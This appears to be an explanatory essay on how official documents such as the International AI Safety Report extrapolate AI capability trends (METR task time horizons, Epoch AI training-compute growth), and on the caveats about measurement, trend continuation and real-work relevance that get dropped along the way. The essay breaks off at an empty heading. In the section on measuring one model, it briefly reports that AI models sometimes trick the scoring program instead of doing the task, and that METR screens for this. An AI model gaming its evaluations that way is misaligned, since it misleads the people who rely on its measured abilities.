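# "If current trends continue": how government documents qualify extrapolations of AI capability, and how the qualifications get lost

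## What an extrapolation of AI progress does and does not say

Government bodies, and the expert groups that work for them, often describe the future of artificial intelligence (AI) by extending the trend of a quantity that has grown steadily. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gives a typical example: "If this trend continues, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027". It adds that they could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the trend holds.

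To interpret the quoted sentence, a reader needs to know the quantity measured, the field of work, the success rate, the past period behind the trend, the condition and the dates. The sentence gives only the condition and the dates, and the sentence before it gives most of the rest. The quantity is the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The field is well-specified software engineering, and the success rate is around 80%. The trend is a doubling every seven months, which Bengio and colleagues elsewhere trace over the past six years. Someone who read only the quoted sentence could easily think it covers office work, science, or tasks in general.

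The measurements come from METR, a US research non-profit. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 software tasks and ran AI models on the same set. "Length" therefore means the time a human expert needs. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page tracking the results.

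### Extrapolation, projection and forecast

An extrapolation extends a line fitted to past data beyond the last data point. This is arithmetic, and someone can do it without believing the result. A projection is a statement of what would follow if certain conditions held, without a claim that they will. A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability.

The same number can be an extrapolation, a projection or a forecast. Kwa and colleagues asked when AI would reach a time horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours, at a 50% success rate. Their central estimate is mid-2029. As an extrapolation, that is the date when the trend line reaches 167 hours. It becomes a projection once they add the conditions that the trend must continue and that performance on their tasks must carry over to real ones. A forecast would also require a judgment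 of how likely those conditions are. Kwa and colleagues warn that real forecasts will have a larger error than "this naive extrapolation", and they attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world relevance, neither of which is included in their calculated range. They use the terms loosely, though, writing in the abstract that the extrapolation "predicts" and referring in a footnote to "our forecasts".

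Probability theory makes the gap precise. Let E be the event (a one-month horizon by mid-2029, say) and C the condition that the trend continues. Then

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

A projection gives only the chance of an event if the current trend continues. A forecast also needs the chance that the trend continues and the chance of the event if it doesn't. That last chance can be large, because progress can also speed up. As an invented example, if the trend has a 50% chance of continuing, and the event has a 90% chance if it continues and a 50% chance if it doesn't, the forecast is 70%. The projection supplies only the 90% figure.

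Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, publicly made both an extrapolation and a forecast from the same data. In January 2026, the best model measured had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that extrapolating the 2019–2025 pace gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster, so her forecast had a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

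Bengio and colleagues also report actual forecasts. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave even odds that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Bengio and colleagues also present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). AI can handle a range of tasks that take people hours if progress stalls, and many professional tasks that take people a month if progress continues. They call all four scenarios plausible and find little expert consensus on which is most likely.

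A projection may be more useful to a policymaker than an unconditional forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how a trajectory would change under different levels of investment. (Language models, under human direction, did most of the drafting of that report for the research organization RAND.) An official who knows that a number depends on investment knows to watch investment, but that advantage is lost when someone repeats the number without the condition.

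### The three trends and who publishes them

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 calculations, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Developers have found that increasing this input improves models in a fairly regular way, but five times the compute does not mean five times the ability.

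Benchmark scores measure ability more directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored as a percentage. Bengio and colleagues report that the best models now answer more than 90% of questions correctly on a benchmark covering undergraduate chemistry, law and other subjects. A trend line through such scores can't be extended far, because no score can exceed 100%. Benchmarks eventually reach a ceiling, where the best models all do so well that their scores no longer show which is better. Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

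The time horizon is appealing partly because it is measured in hours, which have no such maximum. It can keep rising for as long as testers can find hard enough tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report* (the International Report) is the main official document in this field. It grew out of a mandate from world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominate members of its advisory panel. The secretariat is split between Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The writers had full discretion over the content, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government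 that supported it, although the British Crown owns the copyright and ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords.

AISI also publishes its own test results. Sarma and colleagues list it as a government evaluator alongside the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its nearest American counterpart. The International Report, however, synthesizes existing research. Its trend lines rely heavily on two outside groups, METR for time horizons and Epoch AI for training compute, so those figures are already secondhand when they appear in an official document.

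### How much depends on the doubling time

Anything that doubles at a steady rate follows one formula:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

H0 is the starting time horizon, t is the number of months elapsed, and D is the doubling time in months. The exponent t/D is the number of doublings. If the time horizon starts at the International Report's 30 minutes, four values of D give very different results after 24 months.

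| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth factor | Time horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.0 | 8 | 4 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 10.8 | about 5.4 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.1 | 34 | about 17 hours |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | 102 | about 51 hours |

Halving the doubling time D squares the growth factor over the same period, so a modest disagreement about pace becomes the difference between an afternoon's work and more than a week's work.

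METR's data gives some support to all four values. Kwa and colleagues found it unlikely that growth was much slower than one doubling every eight months. Their main result was seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240), and the models of 2024 alone gave 143 days, or 4.7 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 109 days, or 3.6 months, for models released since 2024. The same release introduced a larger set of tasks, on which the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. With a doubling time of 89 days, a time horizon of 30 minutes would grow to about 150 hours in two years.

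These rates describe the 50% time horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same rate at 80%. No starting year is clearly right. A trend that starts later describes current methods better but rests on fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024–2025 and said they had low confidence in that trend.

A small error in D therefore makes a large difference to the extrapolated result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a story in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. The original paper found seven months, and four is close to METR's later figure for models since 2023. In the worked example, a doubling time of four months gives 32 hours, while seven months gives 5.4 hours.

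Forecast dates are less sensitive to the doubling time, D, than forecast levels are. The time to reach a given level is t = D × log2(H/H0), so it grows only in proportion to D. Going from 30 minutes to 167 hours takes 8.4 doublings, which is 59 months at a doubling time of seven months and 30 months at 3.6. Errors in the starting level shift the date even less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a personal reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the seven-month pace. A forecast of "by 2029" will thus seem more reliable than one of "51 hours", although both rest on the same data.

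A time horizon without a stated success rate is ambiguous by more than a year. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of four is two doublings, so in 14 months AI should be able to do 80% of the time what it can do half the time today, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out.

The formula also shows that the International Report's sentence is vague about whether "by" a year means its start or its end. If the 30 minutes applies to the end of 2025, roughly the report's cutoff for evidence, and the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches 1.6 hours at the start of 2027 and 5.4 hours at the end. During 2030 it grows from 58 hours to 190, or from about seven eight-hour days to about 24. "Several hours by 2027" therefore fits the end of that year, while "several days by 2030" fits the start.

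### Three kinds of caveat

Such numbers need three kinds of caveat, which apply to different parts of the formula. Measurement caveats concern whether H0 and D are right, trend caveats concern whether D will stay the same, and real-work caveats concern what an hour of H is worth outside the test.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a physical measurement. Reanalyzing 228 METR tasks, they found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although the formula counts both as 3.3 doublings. Estimates for long tasks also rest on little data. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more,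 and its tracking page marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Two of the four results in the table above exceed that limit. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

AI progress could be faster or slower than the current trend predicts. Kwa and colleagues expect that training models specifically to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would speed up the trend, while limits on compute could slow it down. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly plateau, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030. A good fit to past data can't show which will happen, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. METR notes that if the curve is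 S-shaped, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown in its measurements, which is a reason to take the exponential seriously over the next year or two, but a much weaker reason to rely on it for 2030.

METR's results may not carry over to real work. The human testers whose times served as the baseline had little context for each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. In one check on METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times longer to fix issues than the people who maintained it. The tasks also had clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that calls for judgment, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

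AI time horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks, but it is still disputed whether they also grow more slowly. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which would mean little more than a delay. Naam (2026) disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, he calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer than those seen in the companies' own work. He also calculates that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is one commentator's reconstruction over a few months, so it is weak evidence for now. If he is right, adding "if this trend continues" does not make the extrapolation a safe guide to real work, because the benchmark trend could continue exactly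 as projected while performance on real work fell further behind.

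## Computing power: the growth rates cited and the limits named

Training compute looks like the safest of the three trends to extend, because it depends on chips and electricity, which companies can buy. But even the past figures are estimates, because many developers keep the details of their models secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the estimates could be off by a factor of two. For newer models whose developers disclosed little, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, they could be off by as much as a factor of five, which is one year's growth at the current pace.

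### Three growth figures for 2030

Section 1.3 of the International AI Safety Report 2026, on capabilities by 2030, gives three figures for the growth of training compute. In the main text, Bengio and colleagues write that if the current trend continues until 2030, the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times today's compute, which is five years of fivefold annual growth (5^5 = 3,125). In the key points, they cite forecasts that a 125-fold increase is possible by 2030 "without hitting hard limits in energy, chips, or data". In a technical supplement, they write that existing growth rates imply a 10,000-fold increase from GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, to 2030.

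A quantity that grows G-fold in n years has a yearly growth factor of G^(1/n), which makes the three figures comparable.

| Increase | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000-fold | 2025 to 2030 | 5.0-fold | 5.2 months |
| 10,000-fold | 2023 to 2030 | 3.7-fold | 6.3 months |
| 125-fold | 2025 to 2030 | 2.6-fold | 8.6 months |

Bengio and colleagues do not reconcile these figures. The lowest, 125, equals 5^3, so it may be the same fivefold trend applied to three years instead of five. It could also be a forecast of slower growth, or a cautious statement of how much growth is possible. The section does not make clear which explanation is right. A reader who sees only the key points will get a number 25 times smaller than the one in the main text.

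The 10,000-fold figure is easier to trace because it also appears in the 2025 edition, which gives a growth rate of fourfold a year. If recent trends continued, developers would be using roughly 100 times more training compute by the end of 2026 than 2023's most compute-intensive models used, and 10,000 times more by 2030. The 2025 edition describes this growth as likely feasible, "depending on investment and policy decisions", but considers it more likely that the pace would become infeasible after the 2020s, when data, chip production, capital and local energy supply could all run short.

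Both editions took the figure from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 calculations, and six more years of fourfold annual growth would bring them to about 2 × 10^29. GPT-4 probably used about 2 × 10^25, which gives the factor of 10,000. Epoch concluded that a run of that size would likely be feasible by the end of the decade.

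Bengio and colleagues cite this analysis to support their statement that compute per model could keep growing at current rates without fundamental bottlenecks in chips or energy. But "current rates" meant fourfold annual growth in 2024 and means fivefold in the 2026 edition. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Five years of fivefold growth would multiply that about 3,000 times, to 1.6 × 10^30, which is about eight times the size Epoch judged likely to be feasible. Reaching Epoch's figure would take only a 400-fold increase, or 3.3-fold a year. The 3,000-fold extrapolation is therefore well above the estimate in the study that seems to support it, though still within that study's ranges.

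Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, still puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, which compounds over five years to an increase of between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold.

### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch's 2024 analysis estimated the largest run that each of four physical constraints would allow by 2030.

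| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (calculations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power (training spread over several sites) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

The low end of the first three ranges falls short of a 10,000-fold increase. "Likely feasible" was a judgment about the middle of wide ranges, and the official reports mostly pass on the judgment without the ranges. (The 2025 edition did include a chart of them, with a warning that the uncertainty spans many orders of magnitude.)

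Epoch expected power to run short first. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose 16,000 training chips needed about 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would involve 5,000 times as many calculations. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times more efficient, that lower-precision arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times longer. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's did, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

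The 2025 edition put the power needed for the largest training runs in 2030 at 1 to 5 gigawatts, and Bengio and colleagues now put it at 4 to 16. They compare this with a planned OpenAI data center of 1.2 gigawatts and a Meta site in Louisiana that is expected to exceed 2. They conclude that energy will probably not stop compute from growing before the end of the decade, because new American power infrastructure is likely enough for training runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts, although the top of their own range is well above that. The range comes from a power study by Epoch AI, which estimated the capacity of all American AI data centers at only about 5 gigawatts and training's share of AI power demand at roughly a third.

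A run of 10 gigawatts would also have to be spread over several sites. Epoch expected a single campus to reach 2 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and thought a developer could get 2 to 45 gigawatts by linking data centers in different regions. The power projection depends on training working well across long distances, which the figure of 4 to 16 gigawatts doesn't show.

Training runs also can't keep getting longer indefinitely. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, but there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would need more power at once.

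For chips, Bengio and colleagues write that it seems possible to train systems with 100,000 times more compute than GPT-4 by 2030, ten times what the trend requires. Epoch's central estimate was about 45,000 times GPT-4's compute, because it expected enough capacity for one developer to devote the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips to training. The main obstacles were advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. New factories take three to five years to build, so the supply for 2030 depends largely on decisions companies are making now.

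Chip supply has since become a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs have been growing twice as fast as that, which they can do only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They still have room to do so, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's research list *AI scaling*. But Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that the top companies could capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. If the largest runs grew only as fast as new chip capacity, they would grow about 100-fold in five years. That is close to the International Report's lowest figure, 125-fold, which therefore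 looks less strange than it does beside the 3,000-fold figure.

Data is the most uncertain of the constraints. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10^13 tokens of high-quality text (a token is a word or part of one). Training datasets are already approaching that size and have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Video could supply 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens, but a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph, and developers don't yet know how much models can learn from it. Training data generated by models works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in fields such as creative writing or strategic planning, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. Epoch left this synthetic data out of its estimate, so the data limit could be much looser than the table suggests.

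The constraint in the table's last row arises because training proceeds in steps, and each step takes some minimum time as signals pass between chips, so a run of a few months can contain only a limited number of steps. This matters little at present, and Epoch expected the other three constraints to limit training first.

These four limits leave out money. The first table's 125-fold increase avoids hard limits "in energy, chips, or data", and Epoch stated that a thorough analysis of investment decisions was beyond the scope of its study. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute at about $500 million for a current frontier run and $1–10 billion for the next generation. In Epoch's latest figures, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a single run would grow from $500 million to about $260 billion in five years.

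Bengio and colleagues write that companies may sharply cut their spending if it fails to generate revenue, which would substantially slow the fivefold annual increase in compute. They call uncertainty about future investment a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. But this warning appears in the body of the section and the technical supplement, while the key point with the 125-fold figure begins by saying that investments "are expected to grow significantly". A reader could easily mistake a statement about what is physically possible for one about what companies will do.

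The top AI companies have kept spending so far. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, so their compute would be growing very roughly 4.5- to sixfold a year, in line with the trend in training compute. However, much of this money pays for serving customers rather than training. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up chip production enough to sustain the top companies' growth would require dramatic economic changes.

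Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth will likely continue until 2030, but it names changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as credible reasons for a deviation from the trend. It also names the automation of AI research, which, unlike the limits above, could speed up growth.

### From compute to capability

Predicting ability from compute requires a link between the two, and scaling laws provide part of it. Researchers train models with different amounts of compute and measure the "training loss", which shows how badly a model predicts the next word. As compute rises, the loss falls along a smooth curve, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a fairly predictable amount. According to Bengio and colleagues, the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size.

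Bengio and colleagues also call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". The laws summarize past observations and may fail at untried levels of compute. The 2025 edition added that, despite news reports of a breakdown, nobody had scientifically established one. Even a scaling law that holds perfectly only predicts a technical score. They give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical improvement was consistent with the scaling laws. Its successor, GPT-5, probably used less training compute and did better on a range of tests. Particular skills can also appear suddenly. Models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, a jump that a smooth curve of average performance would not have predicted.

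GPT-5 could perform better with less compute because training methods also improve. Bengio and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency, the performance obtained from a given amount of compute, has grown about threefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. Over five years that range runs from 32-fold to almost 7,800-fold, which adds more uncertainty than the range of compute forecasts does. The Report understates this in its illustration that progress at the upper bound could reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. At sixfold a year, a 100-fold reduction takes only two years and seven months.

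### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to connect compute directly to the time horizon. Their model begins with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ reflects how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

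If experimental compute grows steadily, A soon grows steadily too, at λ/β times the rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute grow in step. The result is

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. They estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms would make the horizon about 2.8 times longer. Everything in front of the last term is constant if the past pattern holds. Time-horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other. (These are logarithmic growth rates, so half of fourfold a year is twofold.)

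The model's most contestable assumption is that only experimental compute limits progress in algorithms, so more researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model applies only until such a point. Adding human researchers to the equation barely changes the result, with halved compute growth reducing time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

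As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. If their theoretical model is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A common slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but there were only 30 data points, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line seemed to flatten at the top. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

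They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. On those projections, compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The time horizon at 50% success would reach one month in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, it would reach one month seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer because 80% horizons are shorter to begin with, so more of their growth would come after compute growth slows.

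The delay could be longer if the flattening in the data is real. Each further gain would then need more compute than the last, and in that version of the model, a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues describe the OpenAI scenario as primarily illustrative, and it rests on one company's plans from 2025.

The same reasoning shows how much the Report's unreconciled figures for compute growth matter. If fivefold growth a year goes with a time horizon that doubles every seven months, the pace the Report uses, then 2.6-fold growth a year would stretch the doubling time to almost 12 months. Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, the 80% horizon would reach about 190 hours (almost five working weeks) by the end of 2030 on the 3,000-fold path, and about 18 hours (a little over two working days) on the 125-fold path. The phrase "tasks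 lasting several days" could fairly describe either.

Recent evidence suggests that the link between compute and capability is looser than this. Both grew steadily until 2025, and any two quantities that grow steadily will look proportional, so that period could not really test how closely they are linked. Since then, METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four, while Epoch's estimate of training-compute growth has stayed at fivefold. Epoch AI reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, against six points a year for models without such training. The acceleration may be narrower than it looks, since Epoch AI notes that it shows up in programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training and computers can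 easily check the answers.

AI may also have begun to speed up its own development, which the model excludes. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that, in the next few years, six years of advances would happen in two. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%. METR's own guess for October 2026, as summarized by Globaia, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes roughly 80% of that speedup to AI, mainly through its help to human researchers, and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and the speedup shrinks to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. If the estimate is even partly right, slower compute growth would still delay the milestones,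 but probably by less than the model's four to seven years.

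## Task length: how a doubling time is estimated and what its makers warn

Unlike training compute, which a developer can count, at least in principle, a time horizon has to be inferred. METR estimates the doubling time in two stages. It first fits a curve to one AI model's successes and failures, which gives that model's horizon. It then fits a line through the horizons of successive models, which gives the doubling time that official documents quote. Most of the known problems are in the first stage.

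### Measuring one model

METR's original suite had 170 tasks in three groups. The first has 66 tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as recognizing which of four files is a shell script. The second has 97 tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and the third has seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Converting a data file to another format, after working out the rules from examples, takes a person 56 minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

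Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by human testers, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. They left out failed attempts. On the two groups of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks they had no human times, so they estimated the length.

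Each AI model then tries every task about eight times, using software that gives it tools, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. METR also looks for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and people review the suspicious ones.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

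p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the other commonly quoted figure:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is one hour and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at four-hour tasks.

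The 80% horizon is calculated from the same h and β, so it is not a separate measurement. If a model improves only at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at any task. METR acknowledged this in a January 2026 note by one of the paper's main authors, who called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought". The 30-minute figure behind the International Report's projection is an 80% horizon.

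A 50% horizon also reflects a mix of tasks that a model consistently completes and tasks it consistently fails, more than even odds on every task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result, whereas independent attempts would have agreed only about 60% of the time. Someone who gives such a model a two-hour task therefore can't count on a second attempt to succeed if the first fails.

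### From horizons to a doubling time

In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings, in about six years. The first stage doesn't use release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential pattern comes from the data and not from METR's assumptions about the curves.

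METR released the result in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The revised title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, includes one of the most important caveats, that the result is about software tasks.

In January 2026, METR revised the suite for Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, models could easily cheat on them, or their scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its testing to Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI developed, which made only a small difference to the results.

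| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold a year) | 131 days (6.9-fold a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold a year) | 89 days (17-fold a year) |

The first row is a weak test of the revision because METR could not rerun the oldest models and reused their earlier results. (METR describes 196 days as seven months, though six and a half would be closer.) In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth, although the two columns cover mostly the same AI models. On the revised tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early models' estimates and raising a recent one's made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty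 from the old ones, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

The starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks. On the revised suite, annual growth is 3.6-fold if the trend starts in 2019 and 17-fold if it starts in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. According to the commentary, developers could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once it makes up a sizable share. The risk of a slowdown makes it less safe to extrapolate from the 89-day doubling time than from the seven-month one, which mostly reflects the years before the speedup.

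### Why the slope can be sturdier than the level

If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be twice as long too. On a logarithmic scale, that moves the whole line up by one doubling and leaves its slope alone. In general, if the measured horizon is k times the true one,

log(kH) = log k + log H

and the constant log k has no effect on the doubling time. Real errors behave partly like this, because all the models take the same test. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model looks better. Kwa and colleagues gave this as their reason for trusting the slope more than any single horizon.

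METR treats each human time as exactly known, although some come from one or two people and others are estimates. In a reanalysis of November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through to the final results. ErnestScribbler also tried counting failed human attempts, since a person who gives up after three hours has shown that the task can take more than three hours. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time still changed by less than 10%.

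Errors that grow with task length change the slope. If METR's task times are right for its shortest tasks but twice the true value for its longest, the error accounts for one of the measured doublings. Over a 10,000-fold range of horizons, which is 13.3 doublings, the true doubling time would be 8% longer than the measured one. But the revised suite shows a rise from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is only 6.5 doublings, and the same error over that range would make the true doubling time 18% longer. The argument that the slope is robust to such errors is therefore stronger for the trend since 2019 than for the recent trends, which are the ones that suggest acceleration.

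When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. The estimates of how long humans take to solve the SWE-bench Verified problems were too low, especially for the easiest ones. This made the weaker models' time horizons too short, so progress from weaker to stronger models looked faster than it was.

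METR's own suite could contain a similar bias. By early 2026 most of its long tasks had estimated times, and according to the January note, Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, which METR's public data can't confirm or rule out. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for the average tester, and AI would be progressing faster than the chart shows.

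### METR's warnings

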